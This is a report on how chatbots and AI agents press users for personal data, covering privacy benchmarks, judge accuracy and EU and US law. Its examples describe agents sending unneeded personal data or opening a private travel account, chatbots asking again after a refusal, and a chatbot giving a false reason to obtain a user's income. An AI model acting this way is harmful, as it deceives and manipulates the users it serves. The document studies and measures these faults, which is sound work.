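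A poor answer after a refusal is harder to interpret, because the chatbot may be withholding a better one. Many companies sell direct access to the models behind their chatbots, so a tester could send the same request to the model without the chatbot's system prompt or the salary. If the model gives a good answer, the chatbot probably didn't need the salary.

### Data that agents collect and pass on

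Newer tests measure needless data use by agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with other software, such as a calendar or a booking service. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, score the personal data that an agent sends to such a service. For each item, they multiply three numbers and then add up the results:

privacy cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2, for software on the user's own device, to 1, for an outside company with no data-protection contract. The third number is 0 if the service needs the item and 1 if it doesn't, so only unneeded items add to the total.

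In their example, a user asks about the weather near their oncologist. The agent sends an outside weather service the name of a cancer hospital (sensitivity 4), its street address (3) and its postcode (3). The exposure is 1, so the cost is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Sending only "New York, NY" would have been enough to get the forecast, and the cost would have been 0.

Li and Xu gave 20 everyday requests to three models from 2024. Between 81% and 88% of the messages the models sent to other services contained unnecessary personal data. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model. Current models may do better, but the scoring method would still apply.

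To rule out the possibility that the extra data might have improved the outcome, *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same fact available from three sources. For example, an agent booking a taxi from an airport needs to know the terminal. It can get the same answer by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page or opening the user's private travel account, which also contains passport details.

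Agents running on five openly available models still opened the confidential source in 30% of completed runs, and in 45% when the user couldn't respond. A general instruction to protect privacy lowered the 30% rate by only about one percentage point. Labelling each source's intrusiveness lowered that rate by seven points, and combining the labels with the instruction lowered it by 15.

Biéchy and colleagues rank asking the user as the least intrusive option. A question lets people see what information the system is requesting and refuse to share it, whereas an agent that opens their travel account gives them no such chance. This is another reason a test should not penalise questions as such.

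### What the benchmarks cover

The best-known test for dark patterns in language models largely ignores personal data. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, wrote prompts designed to provoke manipulative replies and used language models to generate more. They put the resulting 660 prompts to 14 models and had three of those models judge all the replies. The prompts cover six categories:

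- favouring the developer's own products
- building a false friendship to retain the user
- sycophancy
- claiming to be human or to have feelings
- producing harmful content
- changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it

None of DarkBench's six categories measures whether a chatbot draws out personal information. The closest is false friendship, which the judges found in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts. Users may confide more in a friendly chatbot, but DarkBench doesn't examine what they disclose or what the chatbot asks for.

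Across all the categories, the judges found dark patterns in 48% of replies. The prompts were meant to provoke these patterns, and companies have since replaced the models, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often the patterns occur in normal use. Kran and colleagues also couldn't test the private system prompts that companies add to their chatbots. They name nagging as a pattern that DarkBench omits.

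*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2025), a successor with a similar name, doesn't fill the gap. Its 401 examples cover seven categories of harm, such as economic and emotional harm, but none is for privacy. It also tests whether models can recognise a harmful reply that someone else prepared, which doesn't show whether they would write one themselves.

In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 measures of good and bad behaviour. Models did better on privacy and security than in any other area, showing the desired behaviour in 80.6% of the relevant conversations and avoiding the undesirable behaviour in 72.8%. But the area also includes unsafe digital practices and non-consensual sexual exploitation, so a good score doesn't show that a model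 avoids needless questions.

KORA, a set of child-safety tests, comes closest to telling the two apart. According to *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), its privacy category includes both output that "actively solicits" personal information from a minor and output that fails to discourage a child from sharing it. These are different faults, since a chatbot that accepts an address without comment hasn't necessarily asked for it.

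In KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, a language model played a child in conversations with 11 real apps. Ten of them recorded the child's full name, home address and school routine without cautioning the child. KORA held four conversations per app for each of 26 risks, so the evidence on how each app handles personal data is limited. But KORA tested the apps as a child would find them, with the companies' own system prompts and filters in place.

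### Testing with a user who says no

A test with a single prompt can reveal a needless question, but not whether the chatbot accepts a refusal. To detect nagging, a test must let the chatbot ask, have the user decline, and then continue long enough to see if the chatbot asks again. Gradual escalation also takes time to appear. When Zhang and colleagues had chatbots seek a particular kind of information from people, the conversations lasted almost six turns on average.

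Sun and colleagues describe the same problem on websites, where some dark patterns appear only as someone moves from page to page.

Testing thousands of long conversations with people would be slow and expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the user. In ImpactBench, the simulated user has a personality, a goal and instructions for what to do at certain turns, such as mentioning a deadline. It chooses its own words and responds to what the chatbot writes. The instructions for certain turns made repeated conversations easier to compare. Pairs of repeated runs differed on whether they had covered the planned events in 6.1% of cases with these instructions, compared with 18.9% without them.

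The same method would work for testing nagging. The simulated user could decline to name an employer at the third turn and then return to the original request. The test would record whether the chatbot brought up the employer again.

A test for nagging needs a simulated user who objects to the chatbot's requests, but most simulated users put pressure on the chatbot instead. In ImpactBench, experts judged that the user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of the 86 conversations they rated. *CoMPASS* (2026), which tests whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as friends or partners, instructs the simulated user to keep escalating when the chatbot objects.

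Simulated users can also behave unnaturally. In pilot tests for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), simulated users given only a personality either turned hostile immediately or showed no change in emotion. In ImpactBench, however, experts rated 81% of the conversations as somewhat or very realistic.

One risk in privacy tests is that a simulated user will answer every question fully, because language models tend to be helpful. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) limits this by requiring the simulated user to answer only the point in question, in fewer than 20 words, and to challenge vague questions and point out irrelevant ones. These rules make needless questions easy to spot, but real people ramble, feel awkward and confide things nobody asked about. Simulations are therefore better at measuring what a chatbot asks than how much people would reveal.

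The tests are also limited by their short conversations. ImpactBench conversations last at most six turns, and KORA acknowledges that its short chats miss what happens over weeks. Testers would have to return to the same account the next day to find out whether a chatbot with memory still respects a user's refusal.

### Scoring a conversation

Suppose a user named Dev asks a chatbot which bicycle to buy for commuting. The chatbot requests information seven times. After the third request, Dev writes that he would rather not name his employer.

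| Request | What the chatbot wants to know | Does the advice need it? | Does it pursue what Dev refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The length of his commute and how hilly it is | Yes | No |
| 2 | His height | Yes, for the frame size | No |
| 3 | His employer's name, to look for a staff discount | No, he can say whether there is one | No |
| 4 | His budget | Yes | No |
| 5 | Whether his office is in the business park by the river | No | Yes |
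| 6 | His home address, to find bicycle shops | No, a district would be enough | No |
| 7 | His employer's name again | No | Yes |

Four of the seven requests (57%) are unnecessary, at least in the form the chatbot chose. Of the four requests that follow Dev's refusal, two (50%) pursue the same fact. The two scores measure different faults, since a chatbot could ask many needless questions but drop each one as soon as the user declined, or ask only one and keep asking it after the user declined.

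The fifth request could be scored either way, because the location of Dev's office might affect his route and so the choice of tyres. If a scorer accepts that explanation, the share of unnecessary requests falls to three in seven (43%), and only one request in four pursues the refused fact. Because one judgement can change the results this much, at least two people should score the same conversations separately and report how often they disagree.

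Li and Xu's privacy cost counts the data an agent sends, so it wouldn't detect this nagging if Dev never gave in. A test for pressure has to count requests, including those that fail.

One conversation also can't show that the behaviour is predictable. Suppose testers ran the scenario 50 times and the chatbot never returned to the refused question. It could still do so in up to about 6% of such conversations, using the usual 95% confidence limit (roughly 3 divided by the number of runs). At that rate, a chatbot with millions of users could press many people again after they had refused.

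A comparison group would help to explain why the chatbot repeats a question. Dev could refuse to answer the question about his employer in half the conversations and overlook it in the other half, where asking again would be reasonable. If the chatbot asked again equally often in both groups, his refusal had no effect.

### When the judge is wrong

Large tests usually need a language model to do the scoring. As with tools that warn users, the model's false alarms matter most when dark patterns are rare, as they may well be in ordinary chatbots. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, 84.9% of conversations with chatbots that had no instructions to collect data contained few if any requests for it.

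A judge's sensitivity is the share of real dark patterns that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless turns that it does not flag. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 10,000 chatbot turns, 5% of which contain a dark pattern. It flags 450 of the 500 real cases. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 harmless turns, or 475. Only 450 of its 925 flags, or about 49%, are correct.

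The next table applies the same judge to different mixtures of turns.

| Turns that contain a dark pattern | Correct alarms per 10,000 turns | False alarms per 10,000 turns | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

Researchers often test judges on collections in which half the examples are manipulative, and this judge would look excellent on them. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) describes the same collapse when model judges look for hidden manipulative intentions and only 5% of cases contain one. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging sensitivity and specificity instead, which gives 92.5% for this judge in every row. This average is a fair way to compare two judges, but it doesn't tell an investigator what share of alarms are correct.

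The judge's alarms also exaggerate how common the pattern is. It flags 9.25% of turns when the true figure is 5%. Researchers can correct this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies to model judges:

true rate = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.85, or 5%. So even when half of a judge's alarms are false, researchers can estimate the overall rate well if they know the judge's accuracy precisely. If they assumed a specificity of 97% instead of 95%, they would get 7.2%, and if they assumed 93%, they would get 2.7%.

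A sensitivity of 90% may also be optimistic. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a model judge caught 78% of cases on average across eight kinds of risky chatbot behaviour, including encouraging privacy violations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the types of defect in AI agents that handled real transactions. When a judge misses that much, a finding of almost no problems is very weak evidence that there are few.

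Judges can be inconsistent or biased too. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had their judge assess 240 conversations three times each, and its verdict was the same all three times for 82.5% of them. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models as less biased towards their own brand than the other two judges did.

A second check on each alarm can remove many of the false ones. If another judge with the same accuracy checked the 925 alarms and made its mistakes independently, 405 correct alarms and about 24 false ones would remain, so 94% would be correct. Two language models are likely to share some mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a simpler detector decided which cases reached the judge. This raised the share of correct alarms from 80% to 86% but slightly lowered the share of real cases caught. People could also read all 925 flagged turns, which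 is far less work than reading 10,000.

To measure a judge's accuracy, researchers need conversations in which they already know the answer. *AI Watchdog* describes one way to make them, which is to plant ten manipulative messages at chosen turns in otherwise natural conversations, then check that each appeared where intended. A version for privacy could plant needless questions and repeated requests.

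The harmless turns in such a collection matter just as much. If they are all obviously harmless, the judge will seem better at leaving harmless questions alone than it is. They should include questions like the one about room dimensions, where the user benefits from answering. In the 5% example, only about a third of the judge's alarms would be correct if it wrongly flagged 10% of harmless turns instead of 5%.

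## Does the law on dark patterns reach conversation?

A test can show that a chatbot keeps asking for data it doesn't need, but not whether the company behind it has broken the law. Many legal rules on dark patterns were written for screens, and the older laws that could apply to conversation don't mention dark patterns. Joshi and colleagues add that "dark pattern" has a narrower meaning in law than in design. The legal term covers commercial practices that get people to give up something of value, such as money or data, and can miss harm that builds up gradually.

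Suppose Ines asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a sofa. It tells her, then asks for her household income, and she declines to give it. Two turns later the chatbot asks again, which is nagging, and gives a false reason: "I need your income to work out which cleaner is safe for your fabric." She types a figure, and the company uses it to choose ads for her.

### The GDPR

The GDPR clearly covers the false reason the chatbot gave Ines for asking about her income. It applies to chats as well as forms. Article 5 requires companies to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to use it later in ways incompatible with those purposes. The only purpose the chatbot gave Ines was choosing a cleaner. Even if the company's privacy policy mentions advertising, that can't easily make up for a false statement at the moment of collection, because Article 5 also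 requires companies to treat people fairly and transparently.

The request also seems to break the data minimisation rule, because cleaning a sofa doesn't require an income figure. The rule's weakness is that it limits data to what is needed for purposes the company chooses. If the company had openly asked for Ines's income to personalise ads, the figure would have been relevant, and the dispute would have been about whether the company had a legal basis for the advertising.

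Consent is one possible basis. It must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the company must be able to prove that Ines gave it. For advertising, her answer was neither specific nor informed. The company could instead rely on its "legitimate interests", which wouldn't require consent. But it would have to show that it needed the data and that Ines's interests didn't outweigh its own, which would be difficult after it misled her.

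Repeated requests are harder to challenge because no article of the GDPR forbids them. The EDPB's guidelines on deceptive design treat continuous prompting as a problem, but the Board wrote them for social media platforms. They also aren't binding, so a regulator can't fine a chatbot company for ignoring them. A regulator could still apply the same reasoning to a chat, since the guidelines interpret GDPR articles that bind other companies too.

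If Ines had kept refusing, the company would have had no income figure to misuse. The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, so it is poorly suited to cases where a company presses someone for data and doesn't get it. A regulator might rely on Article 25, which requires companies to build data protection into the design of their systems.

### Other European rules

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, comes closer to describing nagging. It prohibits online platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users. It also lets the European Commission issue guidance on specific practices, including repeatedly asking for a choice the user has already made. The DSA defines an online interface as any software, a definition broad enough to include a chat.

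Two limits make the DSA article hard for Ines to use. First, it covers only online platforms, meaning services that store information for their users and make it available to the public. An ordinary private chat doesn't do that, though a chatbot inside a social network might count as part of a platform. Second, even on a platform, the article excludes practices that the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already covers, so a strong case under data protection law weakens the case under the DSA.

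The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices by any business that targets consumers in the EU. The European Commission's proposal to replace it, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), describes the directive as a "general safety net". A false statement about a company's motives can be misleading if it is likely to make a consumer take a "transactional decision" that they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Ines refused before she heard the false reason and agreed afterwards, which is good evidence that the reason changed her mind.

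It is less certain that typing an income into a free chatbot is a transactional decision. The proposal would help by stating that continuing to use a service is one. This would write into law an interpretation that has developed under the directive, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". An ad based on Ines's income almost certainly falls below that threshold. A companion chatbot might exceed it by persuading a lonely user to reveal their bank details, if the user lost their savings as a result.

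### American rules

California's privacy law defines a dark pattern as a "user interface" that has the substantial effect of subverting or impairing a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, but it doesn't define "user interface". A court could reasonably decide that a chatbot's conversation is its interface, since people operate the product by conversing with it. A company could argue that the term means the window and its buttons, and that a generated sentence is content. Connecticut's definition is similar but also includes any practice that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, calls a dark pattern.

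Even if the conversation counts as an interface, the definition has a limited effect. Under California's privacy law, agreement obtained through a dark pattern isn't valid consent, but companies can collect much ordinary data without consent. Ines would probably do better with other parts of that law, which require a company to tell people why it collects their data and to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

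The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" practices in any medium, so it doesn't have to decide what an interface is. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The chatbot's false reason fits this definition well, and Ines's earlier refusal again helps show that the reason mattered to her decision.

Without the false reason, the FTC would have to show that the nagging was unfair. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Ines could have avoided the questions by closing the window. The FTC can add up small harms to many people, but it would need evidence that repeated questions had harmed them. It also generally can't fine a company for a first violation of this rule, only for breaking a later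 order.

### When nobody planned it

Suppose nobody at the company wanted Ines's income. The model had learned in training to ask such questions, it made up the reason, and the figure remains in the chat log. Most of these rules could still apply, because they depend mainly on what happened to the user.

In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a cable company, UPC, had given one customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The court held that this could be a misleading practice even though the error was unintentional and affected only one person. A false statement from a chatbot could be treated the same way, even if other users saw different words.

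Intent matters more for penalties. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that regulators can fine a company under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, but they can order it to change its practices without proving either. California's regulations treat intent as one factor, and a company that knows about a dark pattern and doesn't fix it can't defend itself by saying the pattern was accidental.

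The AI Act is less clear. It refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but also to systems that have the "effect" of distorting behaviour. According to its introductory text, the company needn't have intended to cause significant harm, but it is still arguable whether a habit the model learned by itself is purposeful.

The table applies each rule to Ines's case.

| Rule | Does it cover the false reason? | Does it cover the repeated request? | Main thing to prove | Does intent matter? |
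|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Possibly | The data was unnecessary, or its use differed from the stated purpose | Fines require intent or negligence |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Probably | Possibly, if the pressure was aggressive | The practice was likely to change a transactional decision | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Unlikely | Unlikely | The service is a platform and the exclusion doesn't apply | No |
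| AI Act, Article 5 | Unlikely | Unlikely | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Partly unsettled |
| California privacy law | Probably, through its rules on notice | Possibly | The company gave inadequate notice, or the chat is an interface that impaired choice | One factor among several |
| FTC Act | Yes | Unlikely by itself | The statement misled people about something important to them | No |

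The company that offers a chatbot will usually be legally responsible for what the chatbot writes. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt. The decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but they seem unlikely to accept the argument either.

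Responsibility is harder to assign when one company builds a chatbot on another's model. Under the GDPR, responsibility lies mainly with the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A shop would normally be the controller for its support chatbot. The model's developer could also become a controller if it kept the conversations to train its own models.

Users rarely have the evidence they would need, such as the system prompt and other people's conversations. But European data protection authorities can order companies to hand over information, and the FTC can demand documents. An instruction like those WhatsApp gave its support chatbot would be strong evidence of intent, and an internal test showing that a model ignores refusals would help prove that the company knew.

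### Enforcement so far

Regulators have acted against chatbot companies, but no published decision seems to have treated a chatbot's questions as a dark pattern.

Italy's data protection authority came fairly close to addressing dark patterns in conversation when it acted against Replika, a companion app. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the app's American developer, to stop processing Italian users' data. It noted that the app had no age check and didn't block users even when they said they were children. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million under the GDPR for failing to identify a proper legal basis for its processing, having an inadequate privacy policy and failing to verify users' ages. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. The fine shows that ordinary data protection law applies to intimate conversations, but the authority didn't have to decide whether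 Replika had manipulated anyone into disclosing something.

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about their companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it doesn't seem to have published its findings.

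A Texas investigation more directly concerns the false assurances that some chatbots give about privacy. In August 2025, Attorney General Ken Paxton began examining Meta AI Studio and Character.AI. One of his concerns was that chatbots claimed conversations were confidential while the companies' terms allowed them to log the chats and use them for targeted advertising. Alleging ordinary deception like this wouldn't require a new theory of dark patterns.

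Two state lawsuits make broader claims. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, reports that Kentucky's attorney general accused Character.AI of subjecting children and other residents to an "uncontrolled experiment" without effective safety measures. California's attorney general made a similar allegation in a lawsuit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The courts have yet to rule on either accusation, and both are mainly about safety.

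Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026, and Phillips warns that someone could buy or license its users' conversations. US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal data that would violate a company's privacy policy, so users' protection depends partly on what Character.AI promised in its policy.

### New laws for companions and children

American states have begun to regulate chatbots directly, starting with companions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, notes that people can sue under the California law without waiting for a regulator. New York also has a law on companion chatbots, and Connecticut has passed one,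 SB 5.

California has since added duties for companion chatbots that children can use. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*, these include risk assessments, age assurance, limits on advertising and data, and default settings that only a parent can change. These duties could restrict what a companion does with a child's disclosures, but they wouldn't help an adult such as Ines.

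The European Commission went further in a proposal of 17 September 2026, the EU KIDS Act. It would apply to general chatbots as well as companions if minors can use them. Roeingh (2026) explains in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that by default these systems couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety required it. This would stop a chatbot from using what a minor had confided earlier to prompt them to confide more. Without the exception, a chatbot with no record of a child's suicidal thoughts could miss a serious risk the next day.

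Companies would also have to avoid simulating relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependency. Roeingh points out that this behaviour can come from how developers train a model, which the relevant article doesn't expressly address.

### The Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 10 of the proposal would apply to every business with an online interface, unlike the DSA's ban, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover in some cross-border cases.

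An annex would list designs that are always unfair, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that they affected anyone's decision. A draft leaked shortly before publication listed ten. One of them, according to Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act*, was constant pressure on consumers to change a choice they had already made. If that wording stays, it would fit the chatbot's second request to Ines better than any current rule does. A company might still argue that declining to answer a question isn't a "choice" in the intended sense, or that one repetition isn't constant pressure.

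The proposal also includes a rule against hidden motives, but only for AI agents that can make contracts for consumers. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose this and ask the consumer to confirm, even if the consumer has allowed it to buy without asking (Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026)). If a chatbot asks about someone's income to help advertisers, this rule wouldn't apply to the question, because the chatbot isn't proposing a contract.

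The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act were both still proposals on 1 December 2026, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, and the Digital Fairness Act would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

### Enforce the old rules or write new ones?

Technology companies tend to prefer enforcement of existing law to new rules. Peters (2026), writing for the trade association CCIA Europe, argues in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns* that current rules already cover many of the practices at issue but that authorities haven't fully enforced them. The industry has an interest in avoiding new duties, but Ines's case partly supports the argument, because the GDPR already prohibits the worst part of what happened to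 her.

Consumer and digital rights groups reply that broad principles leave too much open to dispute. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation, criticises central parts of consumer law for being more than 20 years old. The DSA Observatory (2026), a research project at the University of Amsterdam, wants the law to cover "digital commercial practices", including all the influences, designs and interactions people meet online. Under that definition, the law could apply to a chatbot's sentence without anyone having to decide whether it is part of an interface.

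Other critics think the Commission's proposal still expects too much of users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at European Digital Rights, takes this view in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. In *Getting Digital Fairness Right*, Schmon (2026) proposes that browsers and phones automatically send a signal refusing tracking, which companies would have to respect. This could spare people many consent screens, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from asking them about their income.

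The case for enforcing existing law first is stronger when a chatbot gives false reasons for requesting data. European regulators and the FTC already have suitable rules and can demand the evidence, so a new ban would add little unless they enforced it. Existing law is less suited to persistent questions, especially in the United States, where a company that presses people for data without lying probably stays within the FTC's rules. A ban on asking again after a clear refusal would close that gap, but it would need an exception for information that the task requires.
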